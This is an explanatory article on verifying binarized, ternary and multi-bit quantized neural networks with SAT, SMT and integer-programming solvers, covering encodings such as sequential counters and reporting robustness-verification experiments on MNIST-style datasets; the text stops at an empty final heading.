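# Verifying binary, ternary and multi-bit quantized neural networks with constraint solvers

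## What is a quantized network, and what does it mean to verify one?

A quantized neural network stores each of its numbers in a few bits, or even a single bit, where an ordinary network uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Engineers quantize networks so that they can run on phones, cars and other devices with little memory or power to spare. For example, Tesla's driving chip mainly runs 8-bit networks, and the TensorFlow Lite library lets any programmer quantize a network to 8 bits (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *QVIP*, 2022).

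Verifying a network means proving a statement about its behaviour on every input in some set, which testing can't do when the set is large. The most common statement is local robustness, meaning that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same class. Quantization helps with the proof in one respect: a network that computes with a few bits has finitely many states, so a finite set of logical or integer constraints can describe it exactly, including its rounding. A general-purpose constraint solver can then search for an input that violates the statement.

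### Layers, weights and activations

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Training fixes the weights and biases, while the activations change with the network's input. In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from a small patch, and many neurons share the same weights. Both types of layer compute weighted sums, so the same kinds of constraint describe them. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

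Ordinary networks mostly use the non-linear function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Binarized networks use the sign function, which outputs +1 for zero or more and −1 otherwise. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a network as a chain of blocks, each with a weighted sum, then batch normalization, then the sign. Batch normalization rescales a sum y to

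z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ

where μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation from the training phase and α and γ are learned. After training all four are constants.

*In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a neuron with weights 1, −1, 1, no bias, and normalization constants α = 0.1, μ = 1, σ = 1, γ = 0.1. On the inputs 1, 1, −1, the weighted sum is −1, normalization gives 0.1 × (−2) + 0.1 = −0.1, and the neuron outputs −1. On the inputs 1, −1, 1, the sum is 3, normalization gives 0.3, and the output is +1. The real-number arithmetic only determines the sum at which the output flips, so a Boolean formula can replace it.

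### How many values for a weight, how many for an activation

A designer of a quantized network chooses separately how many values a weight may take and how many an activation may take. The literature often conflates these choices. The early method BinaryConnect binarized only the weights, while BinaryNet and XNOR-Net binarized the activations as well. In *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016), Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues used "quantized" for any very low precision in weights and activations, including one bit.

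The term "binarized" is used even more loosely. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) defines it by the activations alone, which means every neuron has binary inputs and outputs. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, require only that some of the weights be binary. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, still call a network binarized when many of its weights are zero, although its weights are then strictly three-valued.

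Below, "binarized neural network" (BNN) means two-valued hidden activations and weights of −1 or +1, and anything else goes by its weights and activations.

| Weights | Activations | What a hidden neuron computes | Usual names in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary (−1, +1) | binary | a sum of inputs with signs, compared with a threshold | binarized network, BNN |
| ternary (−1, 0, +1) | binary | the same, with some inputs left out | often still "binarized" or "sparse BNN" |
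| ternary | multi-bit | a signed sum of small integers, rounded and clamped | ternary or quantized network |
| multi-bit | multi-bit | a sum of integer products, rounded and clamped | quantized network, QNN |

The labels "binary", "ternary" and "multi-bit" describe the hidden layers. The input is usually an image with 8-bit pixels, and the final scores have more than one bit even in a binary network, because they are used to rank the classes.

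Ternary weights were developed to compress networks, without verification in mind. *Ternary weight networks* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2016) presents them as a compromise between binary and full-precision weights, and cites an earlier fixed-point design by Hwang and Sung (2014) with weights +1, 0 and −1. A ternary weight needs two bits of storage, so the network can be up to 16 times smaller than with 32-bit weights. This reduces the image classifier VGG-19 from 500 megabytes to about 32. Ternary weights also allow many more filters than binary ones, with 3⁹ = 19,683 possible patterns for a 3 × 3 filter instead of 2⁹ = 512. A zero weight requires no computation, because the neuron can skip that input.

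Li and colleagues look for the ternary weights and single scaling factor α whose product is closest to the original weights in squared distance. An exact answer is slow to find, so they use threshold ternarization, which sets weights above a threshold T to +1, weights below −T to −1, and the rest to 0. If the original weights follow a uniform or normal distribution, a good T is roughly 0.7 times their average magnitude. For example, the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.6 have an average magnitude of 0.5, so T is 0.35 and the ternary weights are 1, 0, 1 and −1. The best α is then the average magnitude of the three original weights that were not set to 0, about 0.63.

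On ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, a ResNet-18 network with ternary weights reached 61.8% accuracy, compared to 57.5% with binary weights and 65.4% at full precision. The method constrains only the weights, so if a verifier needs activations to take finitely many values, they must be restricted in some other way.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

Multi-bit networks use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. With F fractional bits, the integer n stands for n/2^F. Quantizing a real number means multiplying it by 2^F, rounding to an integer, and clamping the result to the range the available bits can hold.

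Zhang and colleagues give the example of quantizing 1.2345 to 4 bits, of which 2 are fractional. Multiplying by 2² gives 4.938, which rounds to 5. Four signed bits hold the integers from −8 to 7, so the clamp leaves the 5 unchanged, and it represents 5/4 = 1.25. The error would be larger for 2.6, which scales to 10.4, rounds to 10, and is clamped to 7, representing only 1.75.

A whole neuron then takes three steps, which Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, write as three equations:

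1. Integer weighted sum: s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b
2. Shift and round: t = s/2^k, rounded down to an integer
3. Clamp: y = t, but at least 0 and at most 2^N − 1

Multiplying two fixed-point numbers adds their numbers of fractional bits, and the shift removes the surplus. The lower clamp implements ReLU, while the upper clamp keeps the activation within its N bits.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with 4 fractional bits, in which the inputs 0.616 and 0.114 become the integers 10 and 2. A neuron with integer weights 9 and −20 computes 90 − 40 = 50, divides by 16 to get 3.125, and outputs 3. This output represents 0.1875, but the same neuron in the original network outputs 0.217. Errors of this size occur at every neuron and carry into the next layer.

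A verification method is bit-exact when it models the rounding, clamping and overflow of the device's actual arithmetic. Small differences in convention can change the result. A sum of 158 divided by 16 is 9.875, which becomes 10 if the hardware rounds to the nearest integer, as Zhang and colleagues assume, or 9 if it rounds down, as Henzinger and colleagues assume. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, add the bias after the shift rather than before it. Overflow in the weighted sum is usually easy to handle because hardware gives the sum a wider register. By the formula of Henzinger and colleagues, summing 784 products of 8-bit numbers takes about 27 bits, and 32-bit registers are standard.

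Henzinger and colleagues therefore treat one set of trained weights as several different functions, one over the real numbers, one in 32-bit floating point and one in k-bit integers. A statement to verify must specify the arithmetic, because a proof for one version may not hold for another. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) also distinguish between networks whose weights already come from a finite-width arithmetic and "dynamically quantised" networks, where the weights are exact fractions and only the evaluation uses finite-width arithmetic.

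### The query

All the methods turn a property into a search for a counterexample. The desired statement has the form "if the input x is allowed, then the output y is acceptable". The solver receives its negation, as three groups of constraints that must hold together:

x is allowed, and y = f(x), and y is not acceptable.

For local robustness around an image of class c, "allowed" means close to that image, the middle part encodes the arithmetic of every neuron, and "not acceptable" means that some other class scores higher than c. If some values of the variables meet all the constraints, the constraints are satisfiable, and the values of x form an adversarial input, which is a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. If no such values exist, the constraints are unsatisfiable, which proves that the network is robust at that image.

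Checking every input one at a time is infeasible, even when the allowed changes are tiny. MNIST, the standard benchmark of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels per image. If each pixel may change by at most one grey level, a single image has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, a number with 375 digits.

Integer scores can tie, so the constraints that describe a wrong output must include a tie-breaking rule. Zhang and colleagues give the tie to the class with the lower index. Definitions also differ on which class counts as right. Narodytska and colleagues used the true label in 2017, while Zhang and colleagues use the class the network gives the unaltered image. These classes are the same whenever the network classifies that image correctly, and Zhang and colleagues drop the other images from their tests. Jia and Rinard report verifiable accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network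 classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, so misclassified images count as failures.

"Close" nearly always refers to the l-infinity distance, the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may change at once by up to the radius. Papers state this radius in two units. Giacobbe and colleagues count grey levels out of 255 and test radii of 1 and 2. Henzinger and colleagues go up to 4, Narodytska and colleagues in 2020 up to 20, and Zhang and colleagues up to 30. Jia and Rinard scale pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and use radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Multiplying the fractions by 255 converts them to grey levels, so 0.1 is 25.5 levels and 0.3 is 76.5. A radius of 4 levels is about 0.016 on the scale from 0 to 1.

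Even in the same unit, the radii aren't quite comparable as measures of difficulty. Jia and Rinard round the input before passing it to the network, and for adversarial training they suggest rounding steps twice as wide as the radius. A pixel that can change by up to 0.1 in either direction then usually has only two possible rounded values, compared with about fifty for an 8-bit input.

The same form of query covers other properties. Narodytska and colleagues also ask whether two networks agree on every input, and Giacobbe and colleagues ask how much a predicted exam grade can change when only the student's gender changes.

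### The solvers

A SAT solver decides whether a Boolean formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, each a set of literals (variables or their negations), and at least one literal in every clause must be true. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver repeatedly guesses a value for a variable, which is called branching, and then derives the values that follow, which is called propagation. When all literals but one in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. If propagation makes every literal in a clause false, the solver traces which guesses were responsible and adds a new clause that permanently rules out that combination.

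Take the clauses (a or b), (not b or c) and (not b or not c), and suppose the solver guesses that a is false. The clause (a or b) forces b to be true, (not b or c) forces c to be true, and now (not b or not c) has no true literal left. Since the only guess was that a is false, the solver learns the one-literal clause (a). With a true and b false, all the clauses hold. A network produces thousands or millions of clauses, and each learned clause ideally cuts away a large part of the search.

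Pseudo-Boolean solvers such as RoundingSat accept constraints on sums of literals with integer coefficients, e.g. 3a + 2b + c ≥ 4, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. When all the coefficients are 1, the sum is the number of true literals, which is close to what a neuron with binary weights computes.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers extend SAT with other types of variables. For multi-bit networks, the useful type is the bit-vector, a fixed-width integer with a processor's operations, such as addition with overflow, multiplication, shifts and comparisons. The three fixed-point steps translate almost line by line into bit-vector operations. The bit-vector solver Boolector first tries quick search heuristics. If they fail, it uses bit-blasting, which expands every operation into Boolean clauses for a SAT solver. Other SMT solvers reason about linear arithmetic over real numbers.

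Integer linear programming (ILP) works with linear inequalities over whole numbers, and the mixed version (MILP) also allows real-valued variables. Solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX typically drop the whole-number requirement, solve the much easier problem that results, and split into cases on an integer variable that came out fractional. Linear inequalities can't express "if" directly, so encoders use a switch variable d that is 0 or 1 and a very large constant M. The pair z ≥ −M(1 − d) and z < Md forces z to be at least 0 when d is 1 and below 0 when d is 0. This encodes the sign function using one integer variable per neuron.

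### Sound and complete

A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. A method that is both sound and complete is exact, as the SAT, SMT and ILP encodings in the following sections are meant to be. Jia and Rinard use "certification" only for methods that are sound but incomplete, while Narodytska and colleagues (2020) use it for training a network to satisfy a chosen property.

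Interval analysis is the simplest sound but incomplete method. It computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron, layer by layer. In the fixed-point example above, if each input can change by up to 4, the first lies between 6 and 14 and the second between 0 and 6. The neuron with weights 9 and −20 then outputs between 0 and 8, and a neighbour with weights 24 and 17 outputs between 9 and 27. Both ranges are correct, but the pair (0, 9) can never occur, because the neighbour outputs 9 only when the inputs are 6 and 0, and the first neuron then outputs 3. Interval analysis doesn't rule out such impossible pairs, so it may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Gradient-based attacks, by contrast, can find adversarial inputs but can't show that none exists.

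Both guarantees are weaker in practice than in theory. A complete solver may still take too long to answer, so experiments report how many queries it finishes within a time limit. Zhang and colleagues found one query that neither their tool nor the earlier SMT-based one could settle in 24 hours. A sound method can still give wrong answers if its implementation has bugs or rounding errors. According to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly returned wrong conclusions. Verifiers for real-valued networks also usually ignore floating-point rounding, and Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can exploit this to fool a network that was supposedly proven robust. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem, provided that the constraints match the device bit for bit.

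## How is a binary-weight network written as a Boolean formula?

In a binary network, a hidden neuron outputs +1 exactly when enough of its inputs match the signs of their weights. Evaluating the neuron therefore means counting matches, and there are standard ways to write counting as clauses. Narodytska and colleagues worked out the translation in 2017 by starting from a mixed-integer formulation of the network and removing first the real numbers, then the integers.

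### From a weighted sum to a count

Take again the example neuron with weights 1, −1, 1. It outputs +1 when its normalized sum, 0.1(y − 1) + 0.1, is at least zero, which simplifies to y ≥ 0. Batch normalization has disappeared into a threshold. For any neuron with positive α and bias b, the weighted inputs must sum to at least

C = μ − σγ/α − b

The inputs and weights are all −1 or +1, so their products sum to an integer, and rounding C up to an integer doesn't change the neuron's output. If α is negative, the inequality flips and C rounds down instead. If α is zero, the neuron always gives the same output.

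The next step replaces −1 and +1 by false and true, which count as 0 and 1. An input with numerical value v becomes a Boolean x with v = 2x − 1. For the example neuron, v0 − v1 + v2 ≥ 0 turns into 2x0 − 2x1 + 2x2 − 1 ≥ 0, or

x0 − x1 + x2 ≥ 1/2

The minus sign is still a problem, because a count can't contain negative terms. But x1 and its negation always add up to 1, so −x1 equals (not x1) − 1. Moving that −1 to the other side raises the threshold by one:

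x0 + (not x1) + x2 ≥ 3/2

The number of true literals is whole, so the threshold of 3/2 rounds up to 2. The neuron outputs true (+1) exactly when at least two of x0, not-x1 and x2 are true. On the inputs 1, 1, −1, x0 is the only true literal, so the output is −1. On 1, −1, 1, all three literals are true, so the output is +1. Both outputs match the original arithmetic.

Each negative weight raises the threshold by one. However, the general formula for this last step in the 2020 paper by Narodytska and colleagues appears to subtract the number of negative weights. For this neuron, that formula gives a threshold of −1/2, which rounds up to 0. The condition that at least zero literals are true always holds, so the neuron would output +1 on every input. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the 2017 derivation adds the number.

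There is also a shortcut that avoids the bookkeeping. A literal is true exactly when its input times its weight is +1. If t of the n literals are true, the weighted sum is t − (n − t) = 2t − n, and this reaches C when t is at least

k = (C + n)/2, rounded up.

Here C is 0 and n is 3, so k is again 2. The result is a reified cardinality constraint, in which the output variable is true if and only if at least k of the n literals are true.

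The last layer has no sign function, so the formula compares the classes' scores. To check whether class i scores at least as high as class j, it needs only the inputs to which the two classes give opposite weights, because the others contribute equally to both scores. Suppose one class has weights 1, −1 and bias 0.5, and another has weights −1, −1 and bias −0.1. Both give the second input the same weight, so the first class scores higher exactly when the first input is true. With more inputs, the comparison again becomes a count checked against a threshold.

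The input pixels must also be Boolean. Narodytska and colleagues add a batch normalization and sign function in front of the network, which turn each pixel into −1 or +1 depending on which side of a learned grey level it falls. This reduces accuracy by less than one percent. A pixel is then a variable in the query only if the allowed change can move it across its threshold, and otherwise it is a constant.

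### The sequential counter

The direct way to write "at least two of three" is to list every pair of literals. Each of the three pairs needs two clauses, one that makes the output true if both literals are true and one that makes it false if both are false, for six clauses in total. For "at least 50 of 100", the same method takes about 10²⁹ clauses for each output value.

The sequential counter avoids this with auxiliary variables that keep a running total. Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*, modelled it on a hardware circuit that reads the literals one at a time. Let r(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i literals are true. Then

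r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (literal i and r(i − 1, j − 1))

That is, the total has reached j if it had already done so before literal i, or if it stood at j − 1 and literal i is true. For the example neuron on the inputs 1, 1, 1, the counter fills in as follows:

| Literal read | At least 1 so far | At least 2 so far |
|---|---|---|
| x0: true | true | false |
| not-x1: false | true | false |
| x2: true | true | true |

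The counter's grid has one row per input and one column for each total up to k, so it needs about n × k auxiliary variables. The bottom right cell is the neuron's output. Each cell takes about four clauses, two to derive that it is true and two to derive that it is false. Sinz used only about two per cell because he encoded constraints that must always hold. A neuron's output can be true or false, so the solver needs both directions.

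Sinz also described a smaller encoding, a tree of binary adders that needs at most 7n clauses whatever the threshold. With this encoding, a solver may have to search before it detects a violated count. With the sequential counter, propagation alone is enough. Once k literals in an "at most k" constraint are true, the solver immediately derives that all the others are false. *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026) reports that the adder tree is still the smallest known encoding when k is large relative to n, and that the smallest known encoding with full propagation grows as n log k. The paper also gives encodings with about 4n clauses, but only for thresholds that are small compared to n. In its preliminary tests, an encoding without full propagation was competitive on some benchmarks, so it isn't clear that a verifier should always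 use a larger formula to get full propagation.

Even with the sequential counter, the solver can propagate little through a neuron. Suppose that x0 is false in the example neuron. If the output had to be true, the solver could infer that not-x1 and x2 are both true. But the output of a hidden neuron is usually still unknown at that point, so the solver can infer nothing. Narodytska and colleagues argued in 2020 that this makes the solver guess many values before it reaches a contradiction.

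### Splitting the search between layers

The formula for a whole network is a chain of such blocks. Neighbouring blocks share only the activations that pass between them, which are few compared to the auxiliary variables inside the counters. Narodytska and colleagues used this structure in a counterexample-guided search, which splits the formula into a generator and a verifier. The generator contains the allowed image changes and the first layer, and the verifier contains the remaining layers and the condition that the label is wrong.

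The solver uses the generator to find an allowed image and the first-layer activations it produces. It fixes those activations in the verifier and looks for a wrong label. If it finds one, the image is an adversarial input. Otherwise, the solver extracts a subset of the activations that is enough to rule out a wrong label, adds a clause to the generator that forbids this combination, and tries again. The original image is proved robust once the generator has no solutions left.

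This converges faster when those subsets are small. If 30 of 200 first-layer activations are enough to rule out a wrong label, a single new clause eliminates all 2¹⁷⁰ patterns that share those 30 values. If nearly all 200 are needed, each round eliminates far fewer patterns.

### What the first experiments solved

Narodytska and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons on MNIST and on two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with pieces of photographs behind the digits. Accuracy was 95.7%, 71% and 70%, respectively. For each dataset, they drew 200 correctly classified images, 20 per digit, and allowed 300 seconds per query. They first searched for attacks on the half of the pixels that most influence the classification, then on all pixels if they found none. They ran the SAT solver Glucose with and without the split search, and compared it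 with the integer-programming solver SCIP on an equivalent integer encoding. The table shows how many of the 200 queries each method settled.

| Dataset | Radius (grey levels) | ILP | SAT | SAT, split search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 130 | 180 | 171 |
| MNIST | 3 | 148 | 187 | 181 |
| MNIST | 5 | 165 | 191 | 188 |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 125 | 179 | 197 |
| Rotated digits | 3 | 155 | 193 | 198 |
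| Rotated digits | 5 | 170 | 196 | 198 |
| Photo backgrounds | 1 | 143 | 191 | 191 |
| Photo backgrounds | 3 | 67 | 107 | 119 |
| Photo backgrounds | 5 | 70 | 104 | 116 |

The SAT encoding beat the integer encoding in every row. The split search helped on the two harder datasets. On plain MNIST it settled slightly fewer queries, but those it settled took less than half as long on average.

These totals count a query as settled whether it ended in a proof of robustness or an adversarial input. The paper counts proofs separately only for the photo-background dataset, where the split search proved 138 images robust at radius 1, 21 at radius 3 and 4 at radius 5. At radius 5, it found adversarial inputs for 112 images and ran out of time on another 84. On the other two datasets, the totals may also rise with the radius because attacks get easier to find, rather than because more images are proved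 robust.

### Circuits that share their counts

In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) independently reached the same constraint by treating the network as a hardware circuit. Each neuron compares its input bits with its weight bits, counts the matches, and outputs 1 if at least half of them match. The threshold is always half because the neurons have no batch normalization and their bias is an extra input fixed at +1. They wire the neurons together and add a module that outputs 1 if the network violates the property. Two standard hardware tools, Yosys and ABC, then translate the circuit into clauses for the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat.

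Their main idea was to share work between the neurons of a layer. If several neurons have identical weights on some subset of the inputs, they have the same number of matches there, so the circuit can count that part once and reuse the result. Sharing a count over J inputs among I neurons saves (I − 1) × J single-input counts. In their example of three neurons with six inputs each, neurons 1 and 2 have the same weights on two inputs, and neurons 2 and 3 have the same weights on the other four, so the circuit counts 12 bits instead of 18.

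Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even the single best sharing is NP-hard. Their proof uses a graph with the neurons on one side, the inputs on the other, and a line wherever a weight is +1. Neurons that are all connected to the same inputs can share a count, and finding the group with the most lines is the maximum edge biclique problem, which is known to be NP-hard. They also show that no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best saving, unless randomized algorithms can solve SAT much faster than researchers expect. They therefore use a greedy method that goes through the neurons one by one, takes the largest saving it finds for each, and never uses the same weight twice.

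The tests covered 13 queries, with a limit of 90 minutes each. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 neurons for MNIST, and of 500 or 1,000 neurons for German traffic signs. For each query, the solver had to determine whether any input at all, not just one within a set radius, could make two classes score highly at the same time, such as a stop sign and a priority road sign. The solver settled 12 queries with shared counts and 7 without. Sharing cut the time by more than half on most queries that both versions settled. Without sharing, the solver ran out of memory on all four queries for the largest network.

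However, only two of the 12 answers were proofs. In the other ten cases, including all four on the largest network, the solver found an input that produced the high scores. The larger proof, on the network with 500 neurons per layer, showed that no input makes two classes both match at least 95% of the last hidden layer. This is impossible whatever the earlier layers do if the weights of the two classes differ in more than about 50 of 500 places. Even so, the proof took 31 minutes, and 41 with sharing. These results are evidence that SAT solvers can find bad inputs for networks with thousands of neurons, but little evidence that they can prove robustness at that size.

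Narodytska and colleagues doubted in 2020 that neurons could share much of their counting, because nothing in ordinary training makes their rows of weights similar. Two random rows of signs agree in about half of their positions, so sharing between pairs of neurons would save about a quarter of the counting.

### Why the formulas reach millions of clauses

A binary weight can't be zero, so every neuron in a fully connected layer has to count all of its inputs. The counter is narrow when the threshold k is small, and also when k is close to n, because the encoder can then count the false literals instead. It is widest when k is near n/2, and since k = (C + n)/2, k lies there unless C is large.

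For a neuron with n inputs, a sequential counter has about n²/2 auxiliary variables when k is n/2. That is 5,000 variables and 20,000 clauses for 100 inputs, and about 307,000 variables and 1.2 million clauses when the inputs are all 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

In the network that Narodytska and colleagues tested, this estimate gives about 3 million variables for the second, third and fourth hidden layers together. The first layer would add another 61 million if every pixel could change its binarized value. The actual formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. The formulas are presumably so much smaller than the estimate because most pixels can't cross their thresholds at a radius of 5 or less, so they don't add to the count.

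Even a more compact encoding leaves a large formula. The network has almost 198,000 weights, so at 7 clauses per weight, a formula in which all pixels can vary would have about 1.4 million clauses. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* reports encodings with millions of clauses for networks of only a few hundred neurons. One remedy is a solver that handles the counts directly, without translating them into clauses. The other is to let neurons ignore some of their inputs by setting weights to zero. The sequential counter grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a neuron with half of its weights set to zero needs only about a quarter as many clauses.

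## What changes when weights may also be zero?

A zero weight removes an input from a neuron's count. The neuron still becomes a reified cardinality constraint, but over fewer literals, so the Boolean encoding of hidden neurons carries over from binary networks. Narodytska and colleagues used zero weights in 2020 to make the formulas smaller.

### A shorter count

The earlier neuron with weights 1, −1, 1 outputs +1 when at least two of x0, not-x1 and x2 are true. If its weights are changed to 1, 0, 0 and the batch normalization stays the same, the weighted sum is v0. The normalized value is then 0.1(v0 − 1) + 0.1 = 0.1 × v0, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when v0 is +1.

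The formula k = (C + n)/2 gives the same result if n counts only the non-zero weights. C is still 0 and n falls from 3 to 1, so k is 1/2, which rounds up to 1. "At least one of x0" means that the output equals x0. Encoding this takes two clauses, compared with six for "at least two of three".

However, the ternary neuron computes a different function from the binary one. They disagree on two of the eight possible inputs. For example, given 1, 1, −1, the binary neuron outputs −1 and the ternary one outputs +1. The zeros therefore have to appear during training, while the other weights can still adjust. A proof about the ternary network also doesn't apply to the binary network it replaces.

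Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks (Supplementary Material)*, state the general rule that each input contributes x, not-x or nothing, depending on its weight. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) makes the same extension for spiking networks, whose neurons exchange pulses over time, and changes only the expression for each neuron.

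The saving is much larger for wide neurons. If only 5% of the weights are non-zero, the sequential counter for a neuron that takes an MNIST image as input covers about 40 pixels instead of 784 and needs about 800 auxiliary variables instead of 307,000.

### The output layer

The last layer needs a new encoding. In a binary network, two classes' weights for the same input differ by 0, 2 or −2, so dividing the differences by 2 leaves a plain count. With ternary weights, the difference can also be 1 or −1, because one class may have a zero weight where the other doesn't. Some inputs then count twice as much as others, which a cardinality constraint can't express directly.

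In the earlier example, one class had weights 1, −1 and bias 0.5, and the other had weights −1, −1 and bias −0.1. Narodytska and colleagues change the first class's second weight to 0. The first class now scores at least as high as the second when

v0 + 0.5 ≥ −v0 − v1 − 0.1

Replacing each v by 2x − 1 and simplifying gives 2x0 + x1 ≥ 1.2, and the threshold rounds up to 2. The encoding then adds a copy of x0, constrained to equal x0, and requires at least two of x0, its copy and x1 to be true, which happens exactly when x0 is true. This matches the scores, since the first class scores 1.5 and the second at most −0.1 when v0 is +1, while the first scores −0.5 and the second at least −0.1 when v0 is −1.

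The copies at most double the number of literals in a comparison. This adds few literals, because the last layer usually has few inputs. The copies would be unnecessary with a pseudo-Boolean solver, which accepts coefficients other than 1.

### Choosing which weights become zero

Training updates a full-precision version of each quantized weight. Threshold ternarization sets the quantized weight to zero if the full-precision value lies between −T and T, and otherwise keeps only the value's sign. The rule applies every time the network processes training data, so the network loses connections while it learns its task. A zero weight can become nonzero again if its full-precision value leaves the range from −T to T.

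Li and colleagues choose T to keep the ternary weights close to the original ones. This sets about 35% of the weights to zero if they are uniformly distributed, and about 42% if they are normally distributed. Narodytska and colleagues wanted more zeros, so they set T at the 60% to 80% quantile of the weights of a trained binary network, depending on the dataset and the resulting accuracy. This gave a T of 0.04 for MNIST and 0.03 for their other two datasets. The final networks were even sparser than those quantiles suggest, with 3% to 7% of their weights non-zero, presumably because further training moved more weights below the threshold.

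They also used an L1 penalty in some networks, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss and so pushes weights towards zero. Jia and Rinard object that this makes tuning harder, because the penalty and T both control the number of zeros and have to be chosen together.

### Fixing neurons in advance

Even with shorter constraints, a SAT solver can infer little about a neuron's inputs while the neuron's output is unknown. But some neurons have the same output for every network input within the allowed radius. If interval analysis identifies such a neuron before the search, the encoder can replace its output with a constant and drop the "if and only if" constraint.

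For example, suppose a neuron has weights −1, −1 and 1 and normalizes its weighted sum y to 0.1(y + 1) + 0.2. If its first two inputs are −1 for every allowed image, then y lies between 1 and 3, the normalized value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is always +1. Because interval analysis is sound, it never fixes a neuron whose output can change, so the formula remains exact.

Training can make such stable neurons more common. The method comes from Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, who applied it to real-valued ReLU networks. For each neuron with lower bound l and upper bound u, they add a multiple of this term to the training loss:

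−tanh(1 + u × l)

The term is close to −1 if both bounds are far from zero on the same side, and close to +1 if they are far from zero on opposite sides. Minimizing it pushes the two bounds to the same side of zero. On MNIST, this made an MILP-based verifier 4 to 13 times faster.

Narodytska and colleagues adapted the method to the sign function. They binarized the bounds after each layer, as the network does with its activations, and excluded the bounds from the averages that batch normalization computes during training. On average, about 40% of the neurons became stable.

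### What the experiment found

Narodytska and colleagues used a network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs. It has 623,000 weights, about three times as many as their 2017 network. They trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and the MNIST variant with photographs behind the digits, starting from the weights of a full-precision network. The table shows test accuracy and the number of non-zero weights.

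| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Photo backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 96.5%, 623K | 82.1%, 623K | 74.3%, 623K |
| Ternary | 96.4%, 32K | 84.1%, 37K | 78.2%, 41K |
| Ternary, stabilized | 95.9%, 32K | 83.2%, 37K | 78.3%, 38K |
| Ternary with L1 | 96.0%, 20K | 83.7%, 35K | 78.4%, 36K |
| Ternary with L1, stabilized | 95.2%, 20K | 82.9%, 37K | 80.0%, 34K |

Removing about 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and raised it by 2 and 4 points on the other two datasets. Stabilization usually lowered accuracy by up to one point, but not on the dataset with photo backgrounds.

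They then tested local robustness at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 grey levels, with 100 queries per setting. They limited the SAT solver Glucose to 100 seconds per query and the program that writes the formula to 10 gigabytes of memory.

No query on the binary networks was solved. Most runs exceeded the memory limit, and the others ran out of time, because the sequential counters were too large. They need about n²/2 auxiliary variables per neuron, so the second, third and fourth hidden layers alone would need about 48 million variables and 190 million clauses. On the ternary networks, Glucose solved at least 95% of the queries in every setting but one.

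The next table gives the average number of variables and clauses at radius 5.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Photo backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 63K, 224K | 34K, 116K | 24K, 80K |
| Ternary, stabilized | 42K, 146K | 19K, 58K | 12K, 36K |
| Ternary with L1 | 8K, 20K | 34K, 115K | 17K, 53K |
| Ternary with L1, stabilized | 11K, 33K | 12K, 33K | 10K, 28K |

The formulas for the smaller binary networks of 2017 averaged 5 million clauses, 20 to 250 times as many. The L1 penalty helped the solver greatly on MNIST, where it also removed the most weights, and slightly on the other datasets. Stabilization made Glucose about 3 to 6 times faster. It also made the formulas smaller, except on MNIST with the L1 penalty, where they grew from 20,000 to 33,000 clauses.

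They also gave the same queries to the integer-programming solver CPLEX with its default settings. It was slower than Glucose and solved fewer queries, and like Glucose it failed on most queries about networks without sparse weights and stabilization. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, CPLEX took longest at medium radii, while Glucose's times showed no such peak. CPLEX was probably faster at small radii because few pixels can change, which makes proofs easy, and at large radii because adversarial inputs are plentiful.

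### How much easier the queries became

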